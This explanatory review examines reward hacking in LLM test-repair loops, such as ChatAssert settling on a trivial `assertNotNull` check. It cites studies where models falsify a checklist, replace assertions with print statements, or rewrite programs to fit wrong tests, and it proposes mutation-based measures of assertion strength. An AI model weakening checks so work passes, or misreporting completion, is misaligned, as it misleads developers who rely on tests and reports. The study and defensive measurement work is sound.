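# Reward hacking in LLM test-repair loops: how passing displaces strong assertions, and how to reward strength instead

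## Tests, assertions and the repair loop

A unit test is a short program that runs one small part of a larger program, often a single function, and checks the result. Developers collect these tests into suites and rerun the suite after every change to see quickly whether the change broke something. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier surveys in which writing tests by hand could take more than 15% of development time. Large language models now do part of this work, and research on this use grew from eight publications in 2023 to 75 in 2025, by the same review's count.

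A model's first attempt at a test often fails to compile or fails when it runs. Many tools therefore use a generate-execute-repair loop, in which the model writes a test and the tool runs it, returning any error message to the model for another attempt, until the test passes or the tool reaches a limit. The loop yields more tests that run, but it can also yield tests that pass because they check almost nothing. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure stands for.

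### One test taken apart

Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, use a Java test of a class that manages network connections. Its core is three lines long:

```java
Connection conn = getAConn();
cm.add(conn);
assertEquals(1, cm.count(poolKey));
```

The first two lines, the test prefix, create a connection and add it to the connection manager, `cm`, which a separate setup method builds before the test starts. The last line is the assertion, which fails the test unless the manager holds exactly one connection under the key `poolKey`. Some tools take a prefix that already works and have the model write only the assertion. The assertion is harder to write than the prefix because it requires knowing what the code should do, not just how to call it.

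The assertion is this test's oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. Formally, it is a function D that takes a record a of what the tester did to the program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. D may be undefined for some records. The paper also defines an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct.

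Suppose the last line of the connection test were replaced with `assertNotNull(cm)`, which checks only that the manager exists. This assertion would pass even if the manager lost the new connection or stored it twice, both of which the original assertion catches. It is complete, because every correct manager passes it, but badly unsound, because many incorrect managers pass it too. A trivial assertion is one that, like this, almost any version of the program satisfies.

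### Where the expected answer comes from

Suppose a test calls `isLeapYear(1900)` and the function returns false. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses this example because the result is easy to check. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so false is correct, and anyone who knows this rule can write the assertion.

Most software has no ready reference for its correct output. Written specifications may be missing or out of date, and working out the right output by hand may be too expensive. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed to an extreme case, programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Researchers call the difficulty of determining the correct output the oracle problem. Testers can partly work around it by checking a relation between several runs. For instance, they can check that a program's values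 for e^a and e^(−a) multiply to 1 without knowing either value. They can also compare the program with a second version that somebody else wrote independently.

The easiest way to get an expected output for a test is to run the code and assert whatever it returns. This produces a regression oracle, which treats the program's current behaviour as correct and detects later changes to it. An oracle for intended behaviour draws on something outside the code, such as a requirement, the documentation or a person who knows what the program is for. The two kinds give the same expected output as long as the program is correct.

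A regression oracle and an oracle for intended behaviour differ when the code is wrong. Suppose `isLeapYear` lacks the rule about centuries and returns true for 1900. A regression oracle is then `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))`, which passes now but will fail once somebody fixes the bug. An oracle for intended behaviour is `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))`, which fails now and so alerts the developer to the bug. A tool that discards every failing test also discards the one that exposes the bug, a danger that Mathews and colleagues demonstrated in work that Chu and colleagues review.

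An assertion based on a requirement can look identical to one based on a trial run. A reader can't tell from `assertEquals(1, cm.count(poolKey))` where the 1 came from. Of the 83 studies of model-generated oracles that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, just over half use no specification to reach their verdicts.

A model that can see the source code also tends to favour what the code does, even when the task is to judge what is correct. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave four models a piece of Java code, a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. One comparison used only correct assertions, with sound code in one condition and code containing a planted fault in the other. With the whole class and its documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct assertion 60% of the time when the code was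 sound and 47% of the time when it was faulty. DeepSeek V3 fell from 55% to 39%. These models are old and the effect sizes may not carry over to newer ones, but all four accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. Replacing descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0` also lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the models had been inferring the programmer's intention partly from the names.

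### The generate-execute-repair loop, step by step

Tools that write code or translate it between languages use much the same loop as tools that write tests. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern as generating something, validating it, feeding the errors back, and repeating.

LLMs generate assertions from a prompt, and *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) classifies 26 articles on oracle generation by what those prompts contain. The prompts include the program under test in 75% of the articles, the test prefix in 60%, further context of some kind in 55% and worked examples in 10%. They include a specification in 30% and documentation in 20%. Those last two groups may overlap, so at least half of these systems give the model no separate description of what the program should do.

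The model returns a candidate assertion. The tool places it after the prefix and compiles the test. If the compiler reports an error, such as a call to a method that does not exist, the tool sends the message back and requests a new version. If the test compiles, the tool runs it. A failing run typically produces a message like "expected 1 but was 0", and the tool adds it to the next prompt with a request to fix the assertion. The new candidate goes through the same steps.

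The loop stops when a test passes or it reaches the attempt limit, which designers usually pick by habit. Kiecker and colleagues ran several such tools for up to ten repairs each and found that the first three or four produced most of the gain. In a plain chat loop that wrote Java tests, the first repair raised the share of completed tasks by 267% relative to the initial attempt, the second by a further 92% and the third by 12%.

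Throughout the loop, the model works only from the prompt, any earlier attempts the tool has kept, and the latest error message. The error message is useful because it shows the value the program actually produced, but it does not show whether the assertion or the program is wrong. "Expected 1 but was 0" could mean that the assertion is mistaken or that the program has lost a connection. The loop also does not measure how many faulty versions of the program the candidate test would reject, because it never deliberately runs a faulty version. As a result, it ends in the same way whether an assertion pins down the program's behaviour or checks nothing.

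### ChatAssert

Hayet, Scott and d'Amorim (2024) built a loop of this kind for Java, called ChatAssert. It takes a test prefix and the program under test, and returns a set of candidate assertions. It outperformed the earlier assertion-writing tools they compared it with.

Before requesting an assertion, ChatAssert has the model summarise each of the program's own methods called in the prefix. Where the prefix creates an object, the model summarises the whole class instead. ChatAssert puts these summaries in the main prompt with the setup method, the prefix and the focal method, which is the method the assertion most likely targets. It also searches the same test file for similar tests to use as examples. A small code model turns each test into a vector, and ChatAssert keeps those whose cosine similarity to the target test exceeds 0.6. It uses these examples only if it finds more than one,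 which happened for 45% of the tests in the evaluation.

One of the worked cases comes from OrientDB, an open-source database. The prefix creates a document and calls `unsetDirty`, a method that clears the document's "dirty" flag. ChatGPT's first suggestion is `assertTrue(doc.isDirty())`. ChatAssert inserts it, runs the test and, when the test fails, sends the error message back. ChatGPT then generates `assertFalse(doc.isDirty())`, which passes and matches the assertion that OrientDB's own developers wrote.

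This repair is good because the second assertion is correct and as strict as the first. But if `unsetDirty` had a bug that left the flag set, the wrong assertion would have passed on the first attempt, and ChatAssert would have stored it as a success.

ChatAssert handles assertions that don't compile differently from those that compile but fail. The most common compilation error in these assertions is a missing or unknown name. ChatAssert first tries to fix it without the model, by filling the gap with names from the prefix and recompiling after each try, and reports the error to the model only if that doesn't work. Hayet and colleagues call this static repair, and it leaves most of the assertion as the model wrote it. Dynamic repair deals with assertions that compile and then fail, as in the OrientDB case. Here the model may rewrite the entire assertion, and the paper says that ChatAssert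 asks the model to revise it "by circumventing the failure".

ChatAssert keeps two lists in the prompt. The local history holds failed attempts at the current assertion, with their error messages, so that the model avoids repeating them. ChatAssert clears this list whenever it starts on a new assertion. The global history holds assertions that have already passed, so that the model does not produce them again; the main evaluation called for ten candidates per test. Separate limits cap the attempts at one assertion, the static repairs and the search as a whole. ChatAssert adds an assertion to the results if the test compiles and passes. It never checks whether a repaired assertion still tests as much as the one it replaced.

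Hayet and colleagues acknowledge that, with dynamic repair on, ChatAssert assumes the program is free of bugs and blames the assertion for every failure. They defend this choice by arguing that a developer writing a test expects it to pass, and that error messages are a rich source of information. They add that ChatAssert, unlike tools for regression oracles, does not record the program's state, so it is less likely to tie tests to behaviour that should be free to change. This is only partly convincing, because an error message can carry the program's output into the next assertion, so with dynamic repair on, ChatAssert in effect generates regression oracles. In one of their examples, ChatAssert could not produce the correct expected size of a list, 5, with dynamic repair off.

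### Passing as a proxy

A proxy measure is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. When a help desk uses closed tickets as a proxy for solved problems, staff can do well by closing tickets without solving anything. Reward hacking is the same behaviour in a machine-learning system. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward, and the model may come to raise it in ways its designers never wanted. Feedback during use can also steer a model towards the measure while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context reward hacking, and it is the kind that concerns a repair loop.

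The builder of such a loop wants assertions that detect faults, but the loop measures only whether the test compiles and passes. Li and colleagues call this execution success a proxy and describe the behaviour they observed in ChatAssert as "reward-hacking-like". Their caution is fair, because the loop gives no numerical reward and the account does not depend on the model intending to cheat.

It is still sensible to require regression tests to pass, because a test that already fails on the current program can't show whether a later change broke something. Meta's TestGen-LLM, a tool that extends existing test suites, keeps a new test only if it builds, passes repeatedly and increases coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. This filter removes broken tests and many that pass on one run and fail on the next. It has little effect on the assertion, because most of the coverage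 comes from the prefix. For example, the connection test calls `add` whether it ends by checking a count or with `assertNotNull(cm)`.

In Barr and colleagues' notation, a pass establishes only that D(a) is true for a single a, the behaviour of today's program. If we assume, as regression testing does, that today's behaviour is correct, then G(a) is also true, and the oracle has given the right verdict once. Soundness depends on how the oracle judges wrong behaviour, and under this assumption the passing run contains none. Even the assertion `assertTrue(true)` passes every time. To find out what a test would catch, researchers run it against programs that are wrong. They plant small faults, called mutants, and count how many make the test fail.

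## How a repair loop comes to prefer weak assertions

When Li and colleagues gave ChatAssert the connection test, it settled on the trivial assertion `assertNotNull(cm)`. It got there in three attempts:

```java
assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"));   // fails
assertTrue(cm.count("default") > 0);    // fails
assertNotNull(cm);                      // passes
```

The first attempt contains one mistake, the key. The new connection sits under `poolKey`, so the manager finds nothing under `"default"` and returns 0.

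The second attempt keeps the wrong key and loosens the comparison. Even with the right key, the test would no longer catch a manager that stored the connection twice, though it would still catch one that lost it. The third attempt also drops the count, so the test would pass even if `add` did nothing.

The right repair was to correct the key and keep the comparison, as in `assertEquals(1, cm.count(poolKey))`. This assertion passes and is no more complicated than the others, but writing it requires knowing a fact about the test class that a message like "expected 1 but was 0" does not contain.

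### Why weaker assertions pass more often

If every behaviour that satisfies assertion A also satisfies assertion B, then B passes whenever A passes, so B passes at least as often as A over any collection of programs and runs. A also fails whenever B fails, so it kills every mutant that B kills and possibly more.

ChatAssert's three attempts form a chain of this kind. A count of exactly 1 is above zero, and a manager that returns any count is not null. Each step down the chain can only make the test more likely to pass, and requires no knowledge of the program. The right repair is not in the chain, because a count of 1 under `poolKey` implies nothing about the count under `"default"`.

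A loop that stops at the first pass turns this inequality into a selection effect. Suppose a model proposes an exact check with probability e and a trivial one otherwise. Exact checks pass with probability p and trivial ones always pass. Among the assertions the loop accepts, the odds of a trivial check against an exact one are

(1 − e) / (e × p),

which is the odds among the proposals multiplied by 1/p. If exact checks pass half the time, acceptance doubles the odds of a trivial check. This holds whatever the model is trying to do, and a script that drew assertions at random would show the same effect. The effect disappears only when exact checks always pass.

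A loop can also make a test pass without loosening the comparison. *YATE* (2025) describes a test generator that first tries to repair failing assertions by rule, replacing an expected number or string with the value the run produced and reversing checks such as `assertTrue`. Applied to ChatAssert's first attempt, the replacement rule would give `assertEquals(0, cm.count("default"))`. That assertion is as exact in form as the original, but it too would pass if `add` did nothing. It mainly catches managers that file connections under the wrong key, so counting exact-looking assertions would overstate what the repair achieved.

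### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, a loop has three rounds to find a passing assertion for each of 1,000 tests, and it retries only the tests that have not yet passed. Exact checks pass half the time and trivial checks always pass. The model proposes exact checks 90% of the time in round 1, 60% in round 2 and 30% in round 3.

| Round | Tests attempted | Exact checks accepted | Trivial checks accepted | Tests passing so far | Exact checks so far | Trivial share of accepted checks so far |
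|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 100 | 550 | 450 | 18% |
| 2 | 450 | 135 | 180 | 865 | 585 | 32% |
| 3 | 135 | 20 | 95 | 980 | 605 | 38% |

The pass rate climbs from 55% to 98%. The share of tests with an exact check also rises, from 45% to 61%, but the trivial share of accepted checks roughly doubles, so the average accepted assertion is weaker. The loop has not weakened any assertion from round 1, since it keeps all 450 exact checks and adds 155. Reporting only the average strength of accepted assertions would make the loop look harmful, while reporting only the total number of faults caught would make it look like a plain improvement.

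Each trivial check ends the search for a better assertion. If the loop rejected trivial checks and kept trying, with the same proposal rates, it would finish with about 673 exact checks instead of 605. Its pass rate would be only 67%, but a developer could see which 327 tests still lacked an assertion.

If the model kept proposing 90% exact checks, the trivial share of accepted checks would stay at 18% in every round. In this illustration, the stopping rule therefore raises the trivial share from 10% of proposals to 18% of accepted checks, and changes in the model's proposals account for the rest of the increase. Separating the two effects this cleanly depends on every test being equally hard.

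### Four causes of weak repairs

The stopping rule can make late assertions weaker than early ones even when the model's proposals never change. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed a similar effect with programs instead of assertions in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. For each problem in a coding benchmark, they drew 200 independent solutions and simulated accepting the first one that passed the benchmark's own limited tests. They used a larger hidden set of tests to find which accepted solutions were wrong.

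The rate of wrong solutions that passed grew with the number of attempts, even though no attempt drew on an earlier one. Easy problems drop out early, and on the hard ones that remain, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. If a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing.

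The same thing happens in the illustration if some tests are harder than others. Suppose exact checks pass 90% of the time on half the tests and 10% of the time on the other half, and 90% of the model's proposals in every round are exact checks. Trivial checks then make up 18% of the assertions accepted in round 1, 38% in round 2 and 50% in round 3. Li and colleagues found that assertions that first passed at later stages of ChatAssert tended to be weaker. The model may be weakening its assertions after a failure, but a model that never changes its behaviour could produce the same pattern.

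Error messages are another possible cause. "Expected 1 but was 0" reports a mismatch without the reason, and the model can remove the mismatch by loosening the comparison or changing the expected value to 0. People also misread mismatches. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the automatic checks of a coding benchmark. In all but one case, the benchmark's builders had first blamed the model.

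Missing facts harm a test before any error message exists. According to Li and colleagues, earlier tools typically gave the model only the focal method, the setup method and the prefix. The connection test declares `poolKey` as a field of the test class, which is outside all three. A model that never saw the declaration would have had to guess the key, and `"default"` appears to be such a guess.

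The model may also bring habits from its training. Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests, which could teach a model to get tests to pass by any available means. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gave a model write access to its tests during such training, and the model replaced the assertions with print statements.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The study gave each model some incorrect test results and counted the revisions that changed a program to satisfy an incorrect test. The count rose from 61 to 196 for one small model and from 229 to 855 for another. Part of the rise may reflect better coding, because a revision counted only if the new program also passed all the correct public tests. But the second model's first-attempt success rate rose only from 39% to 47%,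 so skill probably explains little of its nearly fourfold increase.

Each cause predicts something different, so a builder can tell them apart by changing one part of the loop at a time:

| Cause | What to do | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Record every proposal, including the rejected ones | For any given test, proposals stay equally strong from round to round, but accepted assertions are weaker than proposals on average |
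| Error messages | Repair the same failed assertion with the usual message, with a bare notice of failure, and with the reason for the mismatch | Repairs are weaker after the usual message than after one of the other two |
| Missing facts | Add the missing declaration to the first prompt and leave the loop alone | More first attempts are both exact and correct |
| Habits from training | Run the same loop with one model before and after reinforcement learning on code | The trained version weakens its assertions more after a failure |

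*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, proposes running paired repair branches from the same initial test to measure how often repair improves a test and how often it makes one worse. This design would suit the error-message comparison.

Li and colleagues write that a model facing a hard failure "takes the path of least resistance", but their experiments do not separate the effect of the repair loop from that of missing facts. Their alternative to ChatAssert supplies more facts and also drops the repair loop, and they did not test a repair loop with those extra facts.

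The causes can also combine. In the connection test, the model probably lacked the key, so its exact check failed. The error message gave no hint of the key, and the stopping rule then accepted the null check. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the bad result, so assigning each cause a percentage of the blame may make no sense.

### In-context reward hacking

In 2024, several groups studied whether feedback could produce reward hacking without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the same model scored each draft against a rubric and suggested changes. Human graders separately scored the drafts with the same rubric, three to a draft, and none saw more than one version of an essay.

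With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round, even though the model's weights never changed. Pan and colleagues define reward hacking as this divergence between the proxy score and the true one, a definition that requires no evidence of intent. The study used only 23 starting essays, and the divergence was smaller with GPT-4.

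A copy of the judge that received each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the running exchange and not simply from using a model as a judge. When the writer and the judge received different amounts of that exchange, the gap between model and human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same ways. That can't happen in a test loop, where a compiler and a test runner do the judging, so the essay study supports the definition more than it explains weak assertions.

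*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) used a setup closer to a test loop. In one task, a model had to report whether a checklist for an experiment was complete. Some items were unfinished and could no longer be done, but the model scored well only if it made the checklist look complete. After a low score, the model saw the score, reflected on how to improve and tried again. GPT-4o-mini falsified the checklist in 2% of these runs but never did so in 10,000 independent single attempts. Other models, given the same chance to reflect, falsified it in up to 97% of runs.

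Those 10,000 independent attempts help to separate the effect of feedback from that of selection. If the loop had merely kept sampling until something scored well, the independent attempts should have turned up the same trick now and then, so the feedback must have changed what the model proposed. The task is an extreme case, though, because it had no honest way to get a high score. Most failing assertions do have an honest repair, although a model without access to the right key may be unable to find it.

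A newer experiment by Chen and colleagues tested the effect of misleading feedback. In each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two of the tests the model could learn from, so that both tests required wrong answers. After each attempt, the model saw one failing test and revised its program, up to eight times. GPT-5 solved 82% of the problems on its first attempt, 71% after one revision and 78% after eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell steadily from 69% to 51%, although it kept improving when the tests were correct. Newer models have since replaced both.

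Chen and colleagues gave the model a wrong test and let it edit a correct program. A test loop can reverse this setup by holding a faulty program fixed while the model edits a correct assertion. In both cases, the model can make the program and test agree by changing the correct one to match the wrong one.

Most models produced few revisions that were blatant tricks. Chen and colleagues classified the revisions using GPT-5, whose labels had matched their own on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the largest category was "semantic drifting", in which the revised program solves a different problem from the one assigned. This often happened because the model inferred from the incorrect test that it had misunderstood the task.

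Even the cruder cases need not involve deceit. In one, the task was to recognise prime numbers, and an altered test required the answer "true" for 0. The model added a special case for 0, as a programmer who trusted the tests might have done, and wrote in a code comment that the change was "per feedback".

### Whether "reward hacking" is the right name

Some definitions of reward hacking depend only on outcomes. Google DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming, a closely related term, as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This definition covers the null check in the connection test and requires neither intent nor a change in weights. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise uses "inference-stage reward hacking" for models whose parameters stay fixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*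 (2026) uses a somewhat narrower definition, which limits reward hacking to exploits of a reward or a measurement.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Pass rate does not meet this definition. In the illustration, a model that wrote only trivial checks would raise the first-round pass rate from 55% to 100% and cut the number of exact checks from 450 to zero. But almost no proxy meets the definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may follow any strategy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant.

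In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues therefore add a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their condition as

J_r(π*_r̃) < J_r(π_ref).

Here r is the true reward, r̃ is the proxy, and J_r is the expected true reward. π*_r̃ is the strategy that scores best on the proxy, and π_ref is a reference strategy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under π_ref, which rules out proxies that nobody would sensibly choose.

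The reference strategy here is a single attempt at each of the 1,000 tests, and the true reward is the number of exact checks accepted. With these definitions, passing correlates with the true reward at 0.82, so it is a reasonable proxy. But the proxy is hackable, because the strategy that maximises passing writes only trivial checks and earns a true reward of zero, compared with 450 for the reference strategy. The three-round loop, however, accepts 605 exact checks, so it earns a higher true reward than the reference strategy.

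The conclusion changes if the builder cares about the average quality of accepted assertions, because the share that are exact checks falls from 82% after one round to 62% after three. Whether this loop counts as reward hacking therefore depends on whether its builder wants as many strong assertions as possible or a test suite whose assertions people can trust.

Another objection is that "reward hacking" should refer only to exploitation during training, which would exclude a repair loop with fixed weights. The LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* recommends this usage. It distinguishes "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces behaviour that scores well but that developers did not want, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in a prompt.

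The model evaluator METR uses the broad sense in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), but notes in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR takes the cheating it observed as evidence that the models had learned to cheat in training. The LessWrong post's author replies in the comments that the cheating could instead come from well-designed training that instils a general persistence, which leads models to cheat when a task is too hard.

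Even "task gaming" may be too strong for the connection test. ChatAssert prompted the model to "fix the generated assert statement", and the null check did stop the test from failing. The prompt included no instruction to preserve the assertion's strength, and the model may have lacked the fact it needed to do so. Stroebl and colleagues also distinguish their result from work on optimising against a flawed reward. The limit they found comes directly from wrong solutions that pass the check and does not require a misaligned reward.

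"In-context reward hacking" is a fair name when feedback demonstrably moves a model's proposals towards passing and away from detecting faults. McKee-Reid and colleagues showed such a shift in their checklist task. The evidence on ChatAssert does not yet show one, because selection and missing facts could produce the same weak assertions. A builder who sees the null check as cheating may look for a more honest model, when adding one field declaration to the prompt might have been enough.

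## Measuring whether an assertion checks anything

Mutation testing measures how much a test checks by running it on mutants, which are copies of the program with one small fault each, such as a negated condition or a changed operator. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if no test kills it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

For an assertion in a repair loop, the procedure has six steps:

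1. Run the test several times on the current program and confirm that it always passes.
2. Create mutants with a tool such as PIT for Java, and use the same set for every assertion in the comparison.
3. Run the test on each mutant.
4. Count the mutants that make it fail.
5. Replace the assertion with `assertTrue(true)`, run the test on the mutants again, and subtract any it still kills. The test prefix kills those without help from the assertion.
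6. Compare the results before and after each repair.

### Five mutants of a connection manager

In a hypothetical version of the connection test, the prefix also reads the count:

```java
Connection conn = getAConn();
cm.add(conn);
int n = cm.count(poolKey);
```

The table shows how three possible assertions fare against five mutants.

| Mutant | Value of `n` | `assertEquals(1, n)` | `assertTrue(n > 0)` | `assertNotNull(cm)` |
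|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add` stores nothing | 0 | killed | killed | survives |
| `add` stores the connection twice | 2 | killed | survives | survives |
| `count` always returns zero | 0 | killed | killed | survives |
| `add` uses the key `"default"` | 0 | killed | killed | survives |
| `count` returns one too many | 2 | killed | survives | survives |
| **Mutants killed** | | **5** | **3** | **0** |

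All three assertions pass on the current program and their tests execute the same lines, so their pass rate and line coverage are identical. Their mutation scores are 100%, 60% and 0%.

Now add a sixth mutant, in which `add` throws an exception. The prefix crashes before the test reaches its last line, so even the null check gets credit for a kill and its score rises to 17%. Step 5 removes this credit. If M is the set of all mutants, K(A) the set killed with assertion A in place, and K₀ the set killed with `assertTrue(true)`, the assertion's own strength is

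|K(A) − K₀| / |M − K₀|,

which brings the three scores back to 100%, 60% and 0%.

Step 6 is difficult because the assertion before a repair usually fails on the current program. ChatAssert's first attempt, `assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"))`, fails on the correct manager and on three of the five mutants. It passes on the other two, whose faults happen to produce a 1. The three failures shouldn't count as kills, because the assertion also fails on the correct manager.

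*YATE*'s rule of replacing only the expected value gives a usable baseline. It produces `assertEquals(0, cm.count("default"))`, which kills two of the five mutants. The correct repair kills all five. The null check that ChatAssert accepted kills none, so it is weaker than even the mechanical repair. The comparison is simpler if the test passed before somebody changed the program, because one can measure the old assertion on mutants of the old program and the new assertion on mutants of the new one.

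### Coverage as a substitute

Coverage takes much less compute to collect than a mutation score, but it records only which code ran, not whether the test checked the result. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between coverage and fault detection after controlling for test suite size.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt et al., 2026) compared tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with existing human-written tests on 29 historical bugs in Python projects. A test counted as detecting a bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. The Gemini tests detected 69% of the bugs and the human-written tests detected 17%, although their average line coverage was similar, at 88.5% and 84.8%.

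The study suggests that tests with similar coverage can differ greatly in fault detection, though the comparison is a little loose because the coverage averages include 23 other tasks without a historical bug. It does not show that models write better tests than humans, because the model had seen the bug description and the fix, while the human-written tests did not target these bugs.

### Kill Golden and Shared Kill Golden

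One assertion can't be expected to kill every mutant of a large class, so a raw mutation score is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues instead compare each generated assertion with the one a human developer wrote for the same test, which they call the golden assertion. Their main measure, Kill Golden, is

KG = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Gᵢ ∩ (Kᵢ ∪ Sᵢ)| / |Kᵢ|.

For test i, Gᵢ is the set of mutants the generated assertion kills, Kᵢ is the set the golden assertion kills, and Sᵢ is the set that survives the golden assertion. Together, Kᵢ and Sᵢ limit the count to mutants within the golden test's scope. A generated test that fails on the current program scores zero. Li and colleagues excluded tests where the mutation tool failed or the golden assertion killed nothing, which left N = 362 of their 500 tests.

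In the five-mutant example, the exact check is the golden assertion, so a generated `assertTrue(n > 0)` would score 3/5, or 60%. If the roles were reversed, the exact check would score 5/3, or 167%, because the numerator includes mutants that the golden assertion missed. A Kill Golden of 100% therefore means that the generated assertions match the human-written ones on average, not that they catch every mutant.

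Kill Golden combines how often a tool's tests pass with how strong the passing ones are. A tool with a 90% pass rate and an average assertion strength of 70% would score 63%, the same as a tool with a 70% pass rate and an average strength of 90%. To separate strength from pass rate, Li and colleagues also report Shared Kill Golden, which averages only over the tests that every method in the comparison passed.

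The shared set depends on which methods are included, so scores from different comparisons aren't comparable. The set also tends to contain the easier tests, because it excludes any test that a repair loop gets to pass but a single-attempt method doesn't. Loops are most likely to produce trivial assertions on hard tests, so Shared Kill Golden may understate how much a loop weakens its assertions.

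Li and colleagues also scored `assertTrue(true)`, which checks nothing. Its Shared Kill Golden was between 36% and 42%, depending on the shared set, because many mutants make the prefix fail before the test reaches the assertion. The assertions' own contribution is therefore measured over the roughly 60 points between 40% and the human level. An assertion that scores 88% covers 48 of those points, or 80%, and a five-point gap between two methods is about 8% of the range.

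### Limits of mutation testing

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If a variable is never negative, for example, changing `n > 0` to `n != 0` has no effect, and no valid test can kill the mutant. These equivalent mutants lower every assertion's raw score, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Kill Golden largely avoids the problem because its denominator contains only mutants that a human-written test has killed.

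Compute time is a more practical obstacle. Running each of 1,000 tests on 200 mutants takes 200,000 runs, or about 28 hours at half a second per run. A builder can reduce the time by mutating only the code that a test reaches and measuring only when a repair has changed an assertion.

Mutants are also simpler than many real bugs. A mutation tool might flip one operator, which is a smaller mistake than forgetting an entire rule, as a programmer might. Still, Sion and April cite evidence that detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults, so a higher mutation score is a reasonable sign of a better test suite.

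But a high score does not show that an assertion is correct. Suppose again that `isLeapYear` wrongly returns true for 1900. The regression oracle `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))` would kill a mutant that returns false, even though that mutant gives the right answer. This happens because mutation testing, like regression testing, treats the current program as the standard.

### Assertions that are too exact

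An assertion that compared the program's source code with a stored copy would kill every mutant, including the equivalent ones. It would also fail if somebody renamed a variable. Mutation testing would give this useless assertion a perfect score, because it doesn't penalize a test for failing on a program that is different but still correct.

Li and colleagues give a more realistic example of an over-exact assertion, one that expects Java to print a response object as `Response@531f4093`. The characters after the @ sign can change from run to run, so the assertion will soon fail even if the code is correct. Checking the response's status code instead would be stable and informative.

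*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a test for a command-line tool whose help text omitted an option. A trial fix solved the reported problem by adding the option to the printed text, but it failed the test, which required `usage()` to return the text as a string. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) classifies a test as overspecified if a reviewer can describe a reasonable correct fix that the test would reject, even if most developers would have chosen the fix it accepts.

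To measure both kinds of error, *LLM-Based Test Generation* proposes running each test suite T on a set P⁺ of correct programs and a set P⁻ of faulty ones:

RejectLegal(T) = (programs in P⁺ that fail T) / |P⁺|

DetectFault(T) = (programs in P⁻ that fail T) / |P⁻|

The source-code comparison would score 100% on both, which exposes the problem. The difficulty is finding correct programs that differ from the original.

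*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to 291 requirements from Python projects. Four coding agents wrote checks for each requirement and could consult a correct program. The checks had to reject a program that violated the requirement and accept both the correct program and at least one alternative that satisfied it.

| Agent's model | Violations detected | False alarms | Both verdicts right |
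|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 21% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 15% | 63% |

GPT-5.6-sol is clearly ahead of GLM-5.3 on detection alone, but it also raised more false alarms. The two models got both verdicts right about equally often.

These false alarms differ slightly from failures under harmless changes. Zhong and colleagues built each alternative by breaking a different requirement of the same feature, so a check that rejects it may have caught a real fault other than the one it was meant to detect. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol raised false alarms on 21% but rejected the original correct program on only 4%.

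When Zhong and colleagues gave the agents a faulty program to consult instead, every agent rejected the correct program more often, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rejection rate reached 41%. The agents were told to follow the written requirement, but their checks still tended to follow the code.

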